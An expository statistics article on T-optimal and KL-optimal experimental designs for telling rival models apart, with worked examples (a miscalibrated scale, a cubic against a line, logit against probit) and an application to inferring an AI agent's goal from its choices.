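# T-optimal and KL-optimal designs for telling rival models apart when responses are random and not Gaussian

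## Rival models, designs and the two criteria

T-optimality and KL-optimality are criteria for planning an experiment to decide between two statistical models. They belong to optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics for choosing, before collecting data, which conditions to observe and how many observations to make under each. Much of that branch is about estimating the parameters of a single model well. A discrimination design is used earlier, when two models are still under consideration. The models might be two dose-response curves for a drug, or two claims about what an AI agent is pursuing. In the agent's case, the experimenter chooses environments, places the agent in them and records what it does.

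A. C. Atkinson and V. V. Fedorov introduced T-optimality in 1975 for measurements with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007) extended the idea to responses with other distributions in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*. Their criterion, KL-optimality, is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

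### Why some tests cannot separate two models

A bathroom scale that reads too high might add 2 kg to every weight, or it might add 5 per cent. Weighing a 40 kg sack can't show which, because the scale would read 42 kg either way, apart from noise. Repeating the weighing averages out the noise, but it doesn't help because both explanations predict the same reading. Weighing a 10 kg dumbbell is more informative, because the first explanation predicts 12 kg and the second predicts 10.5 kg.

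This is harder when the size of the error is unknown. If the explanations are only "adds a fixed amount" and "adds a fixed percentage", the 10 kg dumbbell alone is no better than the sack, since a reading of 12 kg fits an extra 2 kg and an extra 20 per cent equally well. Any single weight has this problem, but two different weights can distinguish the explanations, because 20 per cent on a 70 kg person would be 14 kg, while a fixed 2 kg would still be 2 kg.

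A *test*, written $x$, is one experimental condition, here one weight on the scale. A *design*, written $\xi$, is a probability distribution over tests, and $\xi(x)$ is the share of observations spent on test $x$. The tests with a positive share are the design's *support points*. Real experiments have whole numbers of observations, but López-Fidalgo and Tommasi, in *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, credit the statistician Jack Kiefer with the "wonderful idea" of allowing any probability distribution. A share of 7/8 then means 35 weighings out of 40, but out of 30 it means 26.25, which the experimenter has to round.

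The *presumed-true hypothesis* is the model whose predictions the experimenter holds fixed while computing the design. The experimenter sets its parameters to *nominal* values before collecting any data. The *rival* is the other model, whose parameters can vary to match the presumed-true hypothesis as closely as possible.

### The T-criterion

Let $\eta_1(x,\theta_1)$ be the mean response at test $x$ under the presumed-true hypothesis with nominal parameters $\theta_1$, and $\eta_2(x,\theta_2)$ the mean response under the rival. The T-criterion is

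$$T_{21}(\xi)=\inf_{\theta_2}\sum_{x}\xi(x)\,\big[\eta_1(x,\theta_1)-\eta_2(x,\theta_2)\big]^2 .$$

The criterion squares the difference between the two predicted means at each test, averages the squares using the design's shares as weights, and then minimises that average over the rival's parameters. (The infimum is the greatest lower bound, usually the minimum.) The result measures the misfit that remains when the rival is fitted as closely as possible, and a T-optimal design maximises it.

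The infimum is outside the sum, so the same value of $\theta_2$ must be used for all the tests. If $\theta_2$ could take a different value at each test, the percentage explanation would match the fixed-amount explanation everywhere, and no design could distinguish them.

The scale shows the arithmetic. Presume that it adds 2 kg, and let the rival add an unknown fraction $b$ of the weight, so that the gap at weight $x$ is $2-bx$. Split the weighings evenly between the 10 kg dumbbell and the 70 kg person. The best imitation is then $b=0.032$, which leaves gaps of 1.68 kg at the dumbbell and −0.24 kg at the person, and a criterion value of 1.44 kg². Now give the dumbbell 7/8 of the weighings. The best imitation moves to $b=0.05$, the gaps become 1.5 kg and −1.5 kg, and the criterion rises to 2.25 kg². No other design on weights between 10 and 70 kg does better. (That the two gaps have the same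 size is no accident, and the way to check a design for optimality, which comes with the cubic curve, relies on it.)

A heavy weight has great leverage on a percentage, so a few weighings of the person are enough to determine $b$. The misfit then appears at the dumbbell, so the experimenter wants most of the data there.

A design's *efficiency* is its criterion value divided by the largest value any design attains. The even split has an efficiency of 1.44/2.25, or 64 per cent, so it would need about 56 per cent more weighings to reach the same total squared gap as the best design.

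### KL divergence and the KL-criterion

A squared gap between means works well for Gaussian errors with constant variance but poorly for yes-or-no responses. A rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.11 is much easier to detect than a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, yet the squared gap is the same. The squared gap is undefined for an agent that moves left, right, up or down, because four unordered actions have no mean.

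KL-optimality works with the whole distribution of the response instead. Suppose an observation $y$ has probability $p_1(y)$ under one model and $p_2(y)$ under the other. The ratio $p_1(y)/p_2(y)$, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly that observation favours the first model, and its logarithm adds up over independent observations. The KL divergence is the average of the log-likelihood ratio per observation when $p_1$ is true:

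$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\sum_y p_1(y)\,\ln\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)} .$$

For continuous responses, an integral replaces the sum. Aletti, May and Tommasi (2014) write the theory with the integral in *KL-optimum designs* and point out that discrete responses need only a change of the underlying measure. The same theory therefore covers categorical distributions, which assign probabilities to finitely many unordered outcomes. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

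Take two outcomes, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under $p_1$ and (0.5, 0.5) under $p_2$. Then

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.529-0.161=0.368 \text{ nats},$$

$$D(p_2\,\|\,p_1)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.294+0.805=0.511 \text{ nats}.$$

The two directions differ because they average the same evidence over data from different models. Each time the outcome with probability 0.1 under $p_1$ occurs, it favours $p_2$ by a factor of 5. This outcome occurs half the time if $p_2$ is true, but only a tenth of the time if $p_1$ is true. Evidence for $p_1$ has to accumulate from the other outcome, which favours $p_1$ by a factor of only 1.8.

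The asymmetry can be extreme. If $p_2$ gives probability zero to an outcome that has positive probability under $p_1$, then $D(p_1\|p_2)$ is infinite, because observing that outcome even once rules out $p_2$. $D(p_2\|p_1)$ may still be small.

For the yes-or-no changes above, the divergence from the raised probability to the original one is 0.020 nats when 0.50 rises to 0.60 and 0.169 nats when 0.01 rises to 0.11. The second divergence is more than eight times the first, although the squared gap is the same for both changes.

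The KL-criterion puts this divergence where the T-criterion had the squared gap:

$$I_{21}(\xi)=\inf_{\theta_2}\sum_x \xi(x)\,D\big(p_1(\cdot\mid x,\theta_1)\,\big\|\,p_2(\cdot\mid x,\theta_2)\big).$$

A KL-optimal design maximises $I_{21}$. Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, motivates averaging the divergence over the design with the Neyman–Pearson test, the standard test between two fully specified hypotheses. The test sums log-likelihood ratios over the data, and with $n$ observations the expected sum is $n$ times the design-averaged divergence. The link to statistical power is discussed with the enzyme models. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi write the smallest divergence as the expected log-likelihood of the presumed-true model minus the highest expected log-likelihood that the rival can reach. The rival parameters that minimise the divergence are therefore the values a maximum-likelihood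 fit would tend to approach if the presumed-true model generated a large amount of data under that design.

When the rival has no free parameters, the criterion has no infimum and is a weighted average of the divergences. It is then optimal to put every observation at the point with the largest divergence. Wiens gives an example with two saturating curves, all of whose parameters are fixed, on a range from 0.1 to 5. The optimal design puts all the observations at 0.3, where the curves are furthest apart. He adds that one-point designs make little practical sense, especially when the parameters must still be estimated, but that they give a benchmark for the power other designs can reach.

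For Gaussian responses the two criteria agree. Let the means be $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ in both models. The normalising constants cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving

$$\ln\frac{p_1(y)}{p_2(y)}=\frac{(y-\mu_2)^2-(y-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

When $p_1$ is true, $(y-\mu_1)^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ and $(y-\mu_2)^2$ averages $\sigma^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$. Subtracting gives

$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

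the result that the university lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing and KL Divergence* reach by a slightly longer route. It is symmetric, as the divergence in general is not. It also makes $I_{21}(\xi)$ equal to $T_{21}(\xi)/2\sigma^2$ for every design, and dividing by a constant cannot change which design comes out on top. If the scale's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 kg, the best design's 2.25 kg² amounts to 1.125 nats per weighing.

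The plain squared gap is adequate only when the variances are equal. When the variance changes from test to test, the KL-criterion coincides with a generalised T-criterion that Uciński and Bogacka proposed in 2004, as Tommasi (2024) notes in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*.

### From a goal to a categorical distribution

A *goal hypothesis* is a claim about what an agent pursues that is precise enough to assign a probability to each action in each test. "The agent wants to reach the exit" is not yet a statistical model, because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's possible actions. Turning such a claim into a goal hypothesis usually takes two steps.

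The experimenter starts by assigning every available action a value under the goal. Write $Q_g(x,a)$ for the value of action $a$ in test $x$ under goal $g$: roughly, how much of what the goal counts as good will follow from taking $a$, including later consequences. A softmax function, which in this setting also goes by the name Boltzmann policy, then turns the values into probabilities:

$$p(a\mid x,g)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q_g(x,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q_g(x,a')\}} .$$

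The number $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, whatever the goal. As $\beta$ grows, the best action gets nearly all the probability. Notation varies, so it is worth checking whether a larger parameter makes choices more or less random. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, divides the values by a parameter that it labels an inverse temperature, although increasing it makes the choices more random.

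A cleaning robot is at a junction where the left corridor leads to its charger and the right one to a bare wall. Under the hypothesis that it seeks the charger, left has value 1 and right has value 0, and the softmax with $\beta=2.2$ gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1). Under the hypothesis that it seeks dirt, with equal amounts both ways, the probabilities are (0.5, 0.5). These are the two distributions worked out above, so one observation at this junction provides 0.368 nats on average if the robot seeks the charger and 0.511 if it seeks dirt. If all the dirt were in the left corridor and had the same value as the charger, both hypotheses would give (0.9, 0.1), and an observation there could not distinguish them, as with the 40 kg sack.

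*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from two requirements: better actions get higher probability, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. With three or more actions, the probability ratio of $a$ to $b$ times that of $b$ to $c$ must equal that of $a$ to $c$. The function that maps value differences to ratios therefore turns sums into products, and an increasing function that does this must be exponential.

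The same requirement is also the main weakness, because it makes a goal hypothesis depend on how the experimenter lists the actions. Pitis considers a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent only because there are ten of them. Similarly, listing "turn left" and "turn left slowly" as separate actions makes a left turn more probable under every goal.

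Choices also do not determine $\beta$ on its own, because doubling all the values and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. An inverse temperature is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the values is fixed. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) handles this by setting the temperature to 1. It also notes the deeper difficulty that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If two goals give identical probabilities in every available test, every design scores zero.

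How well the softmax describes a real agent has to be tested. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model, gpt-oss-20b, that moved left, right, up or down through a 9 × 9 grid with a key, a locked door and a goal cell. They reversed the derivation, using a softmax with $\beta=1$ to infer a value for each state from the agent's choices. On held-out data, the fitted values predicted 45.2 per cent of the actions the model took after reasoning and 29.2 per cent of those it was made to take before any reasoning. Random guessing among the four actions would predict 25 per cent. The same method recovered much more structure from the actions of an optimal planner, which suggests that a good part of the shortfall comes from the agent rather than the method. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values to the data, whereas a goal hypothesis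 has to specify them in advance, so its predictions could easily be worse.

### Where the presumption of truth enters

The choice of which model to presume true enters both criteria because $\theta_1$ stays at its nominal value while $\theta_2$ varies. This choice alone can change the design. In the scale example, if the presumed model adds 5 per cent and the rival adds an unknown fixed amount, the best design is an even split between dumbbell and person, instead of the earlier 7/8 against 1/8. The responses are still Gaussian and the squared gap is still symmetric, so the change comes only from which model's parameters can vary.

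In the scale example, the nominal 2 kg only multiplies the criterion, so a wrong value doesn't change the best design. The nominal values matter more in many other models. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) cites earlier work by Dette and colleagues showing that T-optimal designs can be very sensitive to a wrong nominal value. These designs are called *locally optimal* because they are optimal only if the presumed-true hypothesis and its nominal parameters are correct. When one model is a special case of the other, the larger model has to be the one presumed true. Otherwise the rival can reproduce the presumed-true model exactly, and the criterion is zero for every design.

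When the models are hypotheses about an agent's goal, the rival's free parameters may include an inverse temperature $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ the rival predicts uniform choice whatever its goal, so the criterion can never exceed the average divergence from the presumed-true hypothesis to uniform choice. If the agent is presumed to act almost at random, this bound is close to zero, and the presumed-true hypothesis is hard to distinguish from any rival whose $\beta$ is free.

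The KL-criterion also depends on the order of the arguments in $D(p_1\|p_2)$. For example, the robot's tests could include a mirror-image junction, where the dirt hypothesis gives (0.9, 0.1) and the charger hypothesis gives (0.5, 0.5), with all parameters fixed. If the experimenter presumes that the robot seeks the charger, the new junction scores 0.511 against 0.368 for the original and gets all the observations. If the experimenter presumes that it seeks dirt, the original junction gets them all.

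Harman and Müller (2017), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, object that knowing the true model beforehand is "counter to the very aim of the experiment". López-Fidalgo and Tommasi, who helped to create KL-optimality, also call the assumption artificial. The objection is strongest where neither model contains the other, which is the normal situation with two goals. The efficiency lost through a wrong presumption is at least easy to compute, by finding the best design under each presumption and calculating its efficiency under the other. For the scale, the even split keeps 64 per cent efficiency if the error is a fixed amount, while the 7/8 design keeps only 44 per cent if the error is a percentage.

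## A straight line against a known cubic

Experimenters already had two approaches to model discrimination when Atkinson and Fedorov took it up in 1975. In 1965, Hunter and Reiner had suggested fitting both models to the data so far and taking the next observation where the fitted curves are furthest apart. In 1971, Stigler had proposed a criterion for nested models that makes the estimates of the larger model's extra coefficients as precise as possible. Wiens explains that fixing a whole design in advance is harder because the best tests depend on parameters that nobody has yet estimated. Atkinson and Fedorov got around this by presuming that one model is true and its parameters are known. Unlike Stigler's, their criterion also works when neither model contains the other.

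Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, describe an example from the 1975 paper. The curve assumed to be true is a known quadratic, and the rival model is a constant. The T-optimal design puts half the observations at the quadratic's highest point and half at its lowest. The best-fitting constant then lies midway between these two values, and no other pair of observation points leaves the best-fitting constant as far from the curve.

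*Optimal Discrimination Designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009) compares a presumed-true curve, $1+x+x^3$, with a rival straight line, $a+bx$, whose intercept and slope can both vary. Tests can be run at any $x$ from −1 to 1, and the errors are Gaussian with constant variance.

### Finding the optimal designs

The tests −1, 0 and 1 look like a sensible choice, but they are useless here. At each of them $x^3=x$, so the line $1+2x$ agrees with the curve exactly and the criterion is zero. (With shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the same three tests are optimal for telling a quadratic from a line.)

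A better route starts from the rival and looks for the line whose largest gap from the curve, anywhere between −1 and 1, is as small as possible. A line can absorb the curve's constant and linear terms, so the gap has the form $x^3-ux-v$. Since $x^3-ux$ takes equally large positive and negative values, any nonzero $v$ only increases the largest gap. That leaves $u$. The gap has size $1-u$ at the ends of the range and size $2(u/3)^{3/2}$ at its interior turning points, $x=\pm\sqrt{u/3}$. Raising $u$ shrinks the gap at the ends and enlarges it at the turning points, so the best compromise makes the two equal. This happens at $u=3/4$, where both are 0.25. The best line is therefore $1+1.75x$, and the gap is

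$$g(x)=x^3-0.75x,$$

which equals −0.25, 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25 at the tests −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.

For less convenient curves, Dette and Titoff use the Remes algorithm from approximation theory. It starts with a guess at the four peaks, finds the line whose gaps at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign, moves the points to the peaks of the new gap, and repeats. Starting from −0.9, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the algorithm took three rounds to reach the slope of 1.75.

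No design can score more than $0.25^2=1/16$. The squared gap to this line is at most 1/16 at every test, so its average is at most 1/16 whatever the shares, and refitting the line can only lower that average. To reach 1/16, a design must put all its observations at the four peaks, and its shares must make $1+1.75x$ the best-fitting line. By the usual least-squares conditions, that means

$$\sum_x \xi(x)\,g(x)=0,\qquad \sum_x \xi(x)\,x\,g(x)=0.$$

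The shares must also add up to 1. That makes three equations for four shares, so one number, $p$, remains free:

| Test | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $p-1/6$ | $p$ | $2/3-p$ | $1/2-p$ |

Every $p$ from 1/6 to 1/2 gives a T-optimal design. The middle value, $p=1/3$, gives the symmetric shares 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. The design has no test at −1 when $p=1/6$, and none at 1 when $p=1/2$.

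This freedom exists only because the presumed-true curve has no $x^2$ term. *T-Optimal Designs for Discrimination Between Two Polynomial Models* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2012) proved that adding any such term makes the optimal design unique. If the ratio $r$ of the quadratic coefficient to the cubic one is between 0 and 1, the optimal tests are at $-(1+r)/2$, $1/2-r/6$ and 1, with shares 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. As $r$ falls to zero, this design approaches the $p=1/6$ design. Negative ratios give the mirror image, which approaches the $p=1/2$ design. The same paper proved a conjecture that Atkinson made from numerical results in 2010, that the optimal tests for polynomials of degree $n$ and $n-2$ are at cosines of equally spaced angles when the larger polynomial has no term of degree $n-1$. In the cubic case the angles are 0°, 60°, 120° and 180°.

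### The saddle point and the optimality check

The argument that started from the rival's best line works generally. In the notation of the T-criterion, Dette and Titoff's theorem is

$$\sup_{\xi}\,\inf_{\theta_2}\sum_x \xi(x)\big[\eta_1(x,\theta_1)-\eta_2(x,\theta_2)\big]^2=\inf_{\theta_2}\,\sup_{x}\big[\eta_1(x,\theta_1)-\eta_2(x,\theta_2)\big]^2 .$$

On the left, the experimenter chooses a design and then fits the rival to it. The right side is a search for the rival's *best uniform approximation*, the parameter values with the smallest worst-case gap, and involves no design. Mathematicians call this a saddle-point theorem. At the solution, changing either the design or the rival's parameters doesn't improve on the common value, here 1/16.

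The left side can't exceed the right, because an average never exceeds a maximum. For the other direction Dette and Titoff rely on Atkinson and Fedorov's *equivalence theorem*. Let $\theta_2^*$ be the rival's best-fitting parameters under a design $\xi^*$. The design is T-optimal exactly when

$$\big[\eta_1(x,\theta_1)-\eta_2(x,\theta_2^*)\big]^2\le T_{21}(\xi^*)\quad\text{for every test }x .$$

The two sides are equal at the support points, because numbers that never exceed their average must all equal it. This is why the best design for the bathroom scale left gaps of 1.5 kg and −1.5 kg, and no weight between 10 and 70 kg has a gap larger in size. The check requires a unique best fit $\theta_2^*$. A straight line has one if the design includes at least two different tests, but a nonlinear rival may not.

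The theorem lets an experimenter check whether a design is optimal by inspecting a single curve instead of comparing the design with all others. If the observations are divided equally among −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, the best line leaves the gap $x^3-0.911x$, and the criterion is 0.0395. But the squared gap reaches 0.112 near $x=\pm0.55$, so the design isn't optimal and needs observations closer to those two points. The peak also bounds the loss of efficiency, because no design could score more than 0.112 against this line. The equal design must therefore be at least 35 per cent efficient, and its actual efficiency is 0.0395/0.0625, or 63 per cent. Both theorems also hold for KL-optimality, with the divergence in place of the squared gap, and the analysis of the enzyme models uses them along with a search algorithm.

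### How the criterion relates to power

After collecting the data, an experimenter would normally test the line against the cubic with an F-test, which compares how much scatter each model leaves unexplained. If the cubic is true, the test statistic follows a noncentral F distribution. Its *noncentrality parameter* measures how far the departure from the line shifts the statistic, and here it equals

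$$\frac{n\,T_{21}(\xi)}{\sigma^2}$$

for $n$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$. With the degrees of freedom held fixed, a larger noncentrality parameter always means higher power.

That formula is exact for linear models. For nonlinear nested models, Dette and Titoff derive the link for the likelihood ratio test in large samples, using *local alternatives*, in which the larger model's extra parameters shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the sample size $n$ grows. If the departure stayed fixed, the power of every design with a positive criterion would tend to 1, and the designs would look equally good. With local alternatives, the squared gap per observation falls like $1/n$, so the noncentrality parameter, which adds up the gaps over $n$ observations, converges to a finite value. Apart from the factor $\sigma^2$, that value is the T-criterion for the unshrunk departure. This interpretation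 requires nested models, although the theorems above don't.

Dette and colleagues simulated the difference in power with 48 observations and standard normal errors. The T-optimal design put 8, 16, 16 and 8 observations at −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the equally spaced design put 12 at each of −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. When the cubic coefficient was 1, the T-optimal design detected the departure in 30.1 per cent of runs and the equally spaced design in 21.8 per cent. When it was 2, the figures were 89.6 and 63.8 per cent. The noncentrality parameters for a coefficient of 1 are 3 and 1.9, so the formula would suggest a gain of this size.

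### Why three tests can be enough, and what they miss

A cubic has four coefficients, yet the $p=1/6$ design has only three tests. A recent geometric treatment of lack-of-fit testing makes it easy to see how this can happen. De Boi and Van Soom (2026), in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?*, start from the relations that a model forces on its noiseless responses. At the tests −0.5, 0.5 and 1, every straight line satisfies

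$$y(-0.5)-3\,y(0.5)+2\,y(1)=0 .$$

On the curve $1+x+x^3$ the same combination equals 1.5. These three tests can supply no other evidence against a line, and the scatter among repeated observations is informative only about the noise.

It also explains the shares. Replace each $y$ by the average of the observations at that test. With shares $w_1,w_2,w_3$, the combination then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{1}{w_1}+\frac{9}{w_2}+\frac{4}{w_3}\right),$$

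which is smallest when the shares are proportional to the sizes of the coefficients, 1, 3 and 2. These are the T-optimal shares of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The minimum variance is $36\sigma^2/n$, so the squared signal divided by the variance is $1.5^2n/36\sigma^2=n/16\sigma^2$, the noncentrality parameter again. In De Boi and Van Soom's terms, the T-criterion is the squared length of the part of the departure that the rival can't reproduce on the chosen tests.

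However, these three tests cannot detect some kinds of curvature. For $x^2$ the combination also equals 1.5, so for $x^3-x^2$ it is zero. If the true curve were $1+x-x^2+x^3$, its values at the three tests would lie on a straight line, and no number of observations there would reveal the curvature. De Boi and Van Soom simulated a simpler version of this failure, with 40 observations split between the two ends of an interval. A residual test rejected straightness only 5 per cent of the time, which is its error rate when the line is true, however strong the curvature. With four of the observations moved to the centre, the power was 68 per cent for a curvature of $0.125x^2$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

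Small numbers of tests are typical of T-optimality. Dette and Titoff show that if the rival is linear with $m$ parameters, some T-optimal design has at most $m+1$ support points, however many parameters the larger model has. They prove this by showing that a T-optimal design is also the design that estimates $\beta$ most precisely in

$$y=a+bx+\beta\,\eta_1(x)+\text{error},$$

where $\eta_1$ is the presumed-true curve. The presumption fixes the curve's shape and leaves only its size to estimate, which takes one test more than fitting the line does.

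A cubic has four coefficients, so it can't be fitted to observations from only three tests. The experimenter therefore can't run the F-test against the cubic, or estimate the curve after rejecting the line. Atkinson and Fedorov's original algorithm finds only the $p=1/6$ design. When there is a family of optimal designs, the experimenter can solve the problem without losing efficiency by choosing $p=1/3$. This maximises the product of the four shares, and so the determinant of the cubic's information matrix, a standard measure of how precisely a design estimates all four coefficients. When the optimal design is unique, the experimenter has to give up a little efficiency. Dette and Titoff, for example, moved 2 per cent of the observations to an extra test.

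They also tried this with one exponential curve against a sum of two. The larger model has four parameters, and the T-optimal design has three tests. The modified T-optimal design had the highest power when both exponents had the same sign. But in many cases, its parameter estimates had mean squared errors at least twice those from designs based on Stigler's criterion.

### Reversing the roles

The line is nested in the cubic, so the cubic has to be the presumed-true model. If the line were presumed true, the cubic could match it exactly by setting its quadratic and cubic coefficients to zero, and every design would score zero. Presuming the cubic true doesn't require believing in it. A cubic always fits the data at least as well as a line does, so support for the line can come only from a failure to reject it. That failure means little unless the design would probably have led to a rejection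 if the cubic were true. The T-criterion improves that probability when the cubic is the presumed-true model.

The reversed problem can be solved if the experimenter restricts the rival. Suppose the rival has no quadratic term and its cubic coefficient is at least 1. The closest such curve to the line has a cubic coefficient of exactly 1, so the gaps are the same as before and the whole family of designs is optimal again. If the rival may also have any quadratic coefficient, only the symmetric design, $p=1/3$, remains optimal. To set the restriction, experimenters must specify the smallest departure worth detecting, which they often find easier than naming the true curve.

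### Comparison with Stigler's design

Stigler's criterion for this problem, $D_2$-optimality, minimises the area of the joint confidence region for the quadratic and cubic coefficients. It needs no nominal values. Dette and Titoff compared the $D_2$-optimal design with two T-optimal ones, for true curves of the form $1+x+cx^2+dx^3$. The T-criterion for each design follows from a least-squares calculation:

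| Design | Tests | Shares | T-criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-optimal, $p=1/6$ | −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | $(c+d)^2/16$ |
| T-optimal, $p=1/3$ | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 | $d^2/16+c^2/8$ |
| $D_2$-optimal | −1, −0.408, 0.408, 1 | 1/5, 3/10, 3/10, 1/5 | $d^2/18+c^2/6$ |

The simulation used 50 observations, an error variance of 0.1 and an F-test of $c=d=0$ at the 5 per cent level. In the $p=1/6$ design, 2 per cent of the observations were moved to −1 to make the test possible.

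The design with the highest power depended on the true coefficients, mostly as the formulas predict. When the true curve was purely quadratic ($d=0$), the $D_2$-optimal design always had the highest power and the modified $p=1/6$ design the lowest. When $c$ was 0.05 or 0.1, the modified design did worse than the other two for small $d$ and better for large $d$. According to the formulas, it should outperform the $D_2$-optimal design roughly when $c$ is between 0 and $1.25d$.

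For $c=0$ and moderate or large $d$, Dette and Titoff found that both four-test designs had some advantage over the modified design. But in this setting the power of the F-test depends on the design only through the criterion, which is about $0.062d^2$ for the modified design and $0.056d^2$ for the $D_2$-optimal design. The modified design should therefore have more power than the $D_2$-optimal design, and the reported advantage of $D_2$ is more likely to be chance variation in a small simulation than a real effect.

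The differences in estimation were larger. When the true curve was $1+x+x^3$, the mean squared error of the estimated quadratic coefficient was 0.012 under the $D_2$-optimal design, 0.016 under the symmetric T-optimal design and 0.0545 under the modified design. The corresponding errors for the cubic coefficient were 0.036, 0.032 and 0.0766. An experimenter who expects to fit the cubic afterwards has little reason to use the modified design, even where it has slightly more power.

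### What wrong nominal values cost

When $c=0$, the size of the cubic coefficient $d$ does not affect the optimal design, just as the nominal 2 kg did not for the bathroom scale. The ratio of $c$ to $d$ does matter. Suppose the experimenter computes a design for $c=0$ but the truth is $c=d$. The best possible criterion value is then $0.351d^2$. The $p=1/6$ design reaches 71 per cent of it, the symmetric design 53 per cent and the $D_2$-optimal design 63 per cent. If the truth is $c=-d$, the figures for the symmetric and $D_2$-optimal designs stay the same, but the $p=1/6$ design falls to zero and cannot distinguish the cubic from a straight line. Moving 2 per cent of its observations to −1 raises this only to about 11 per cent.

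This sensitivity arises even though both models are linear in their parameters, a case in which most other design criteria don't depend on nominal values. The sensitivity disappears when the larger model has only one extra term, as Atkinson and Bogacka note for a quadratic against a line.

Nonlinear models can be much more sensitive. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs*, studied two saturating curves on the range from 1 to 2. The rival was the Michaelis–Menten curve, a standard model of reaction speed, and the presumed-true model was the EMAX curve, which adds a constant:

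$$\eta_2=\frac{v\,x}{k+x},\qquad \eta_1=e+\frac{v\,x}{k+x}.$$

The optimal design always used tests 1 and 2 and one test between them, but their shares could change greatly. With $e=-1/2$, the share at test 1 was 4 per cent for $k=2$ and 62 per cent for $k=1$.

They then computed designs for $e=-1/4$ when the true value was −1, with $v=1$. For true values of $k$ between 2 and 3, or between 5.5 and 6, the efficiency was between 15 and 40 per cent. For $k$ between 3 and 5.5 it was below 15 per cent, so the experimenter would need more than six times as many observations to match the best design. A design aimed at good worst-case efficiency over a range of nominal values did substantially better. Such designs, and designs that average over a prior distribution, appear again in the discussion of cases where neither hypothesis can be presumed true.

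For linear models, Dette and colleagues show that if the larger model has $s$ extra terms, the design with the best worst-case efficiency keeps at least $1/s$ of the attainable criterion value, whatever the true coefficients. They derive the bound from the design that is optimal under Stigler's criterion. For the line and the cubic, $s=2$, so the $D_2$-optimal design is always at least 50 per cent efficient, while the $p=1/6$ design can range from fully efficient to useless.

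## Two models of a yes-or-no response

In the cubic example, the noise had the same variance at every test. The variance of a yes-or-no response instead depends on the probability of "yes". If that probability is $\pi$, the variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 at $\pi=0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as $\pi$ approaches 0 or 1.

The usual models start from a linear predictor, $\eta=\theta_0+\theta_1x$, and turn it into the probability of a "yes" with an S-shaped curve. The logit model uses the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and the probit model uses $\Phi(\eta)$, the cumulative normal distribution. In a toxicity experiment, $x$ might be the logarithm of the dose, and "yes" might mean that the animal died.

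The two curves are very hard to tell apart except in the tails (Giles, 2016, *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*). For example, a logit curve with $\eta=2+2x$ and a probit curve with $\eta=1.09+1.09x$ are never more than about 2.5 percentage points apart. At $x=-6$, however, the logit model gives one "yes" in 22,000 and the probit model one in 40 million. Such differences matter when researchers extrapolate to low doses. Ponce de Leon (1993), in *Optimum Experimental Design for Model Discrimination and Generalized Linear Models*, quotes a warning from cancer research that models which fit the data about equally well can predict low-dose risks that differ by many orders of magnitude.

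### Chambers and Cox's three doses

E. A. Chambers and D. R. Cox worked out a design for this pair of models in 1967. Cochran's *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions* (1972) describes their method. Chambers and Cox took the probit model as the null hypothesis and looked for the three doses, and the share of observations at each, that would give a test the most power in large samples if the logit model were true. The null hypothesis here corresponds to the rival model, and the alternative to the model presumed true. They then repeated the calculation with the models swapped. The best doses were similar in both cases, so they could construct a good compromise design.

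The design that Ponce de Leon quotes from Chambers and Cox's paper puts 11.7, 21.4 and 66.9 per cent of the observations at doses where the probit model predicts "yes" with probabilities of 0.215, 0.785 and 0.9964. Two thirds of the observations are thus at a dose that kills almost every animal. Chambers and Cox explained that the two lower doses are probably needed to estimate the curve's two parameters, while the top dose separates the models. Cochran points out that such an experiment needs a large sample and may lead to rejecting both models or neither.

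Yanagisawa extended the method to other curves and any number of doses in *Designs for discrimination between binary response models* (1988), and proved that under certain conditions power is greatest when the test statistic has one degree of freedom. For curves with two parameters, that means three doses.

### Deviance in place of squared error

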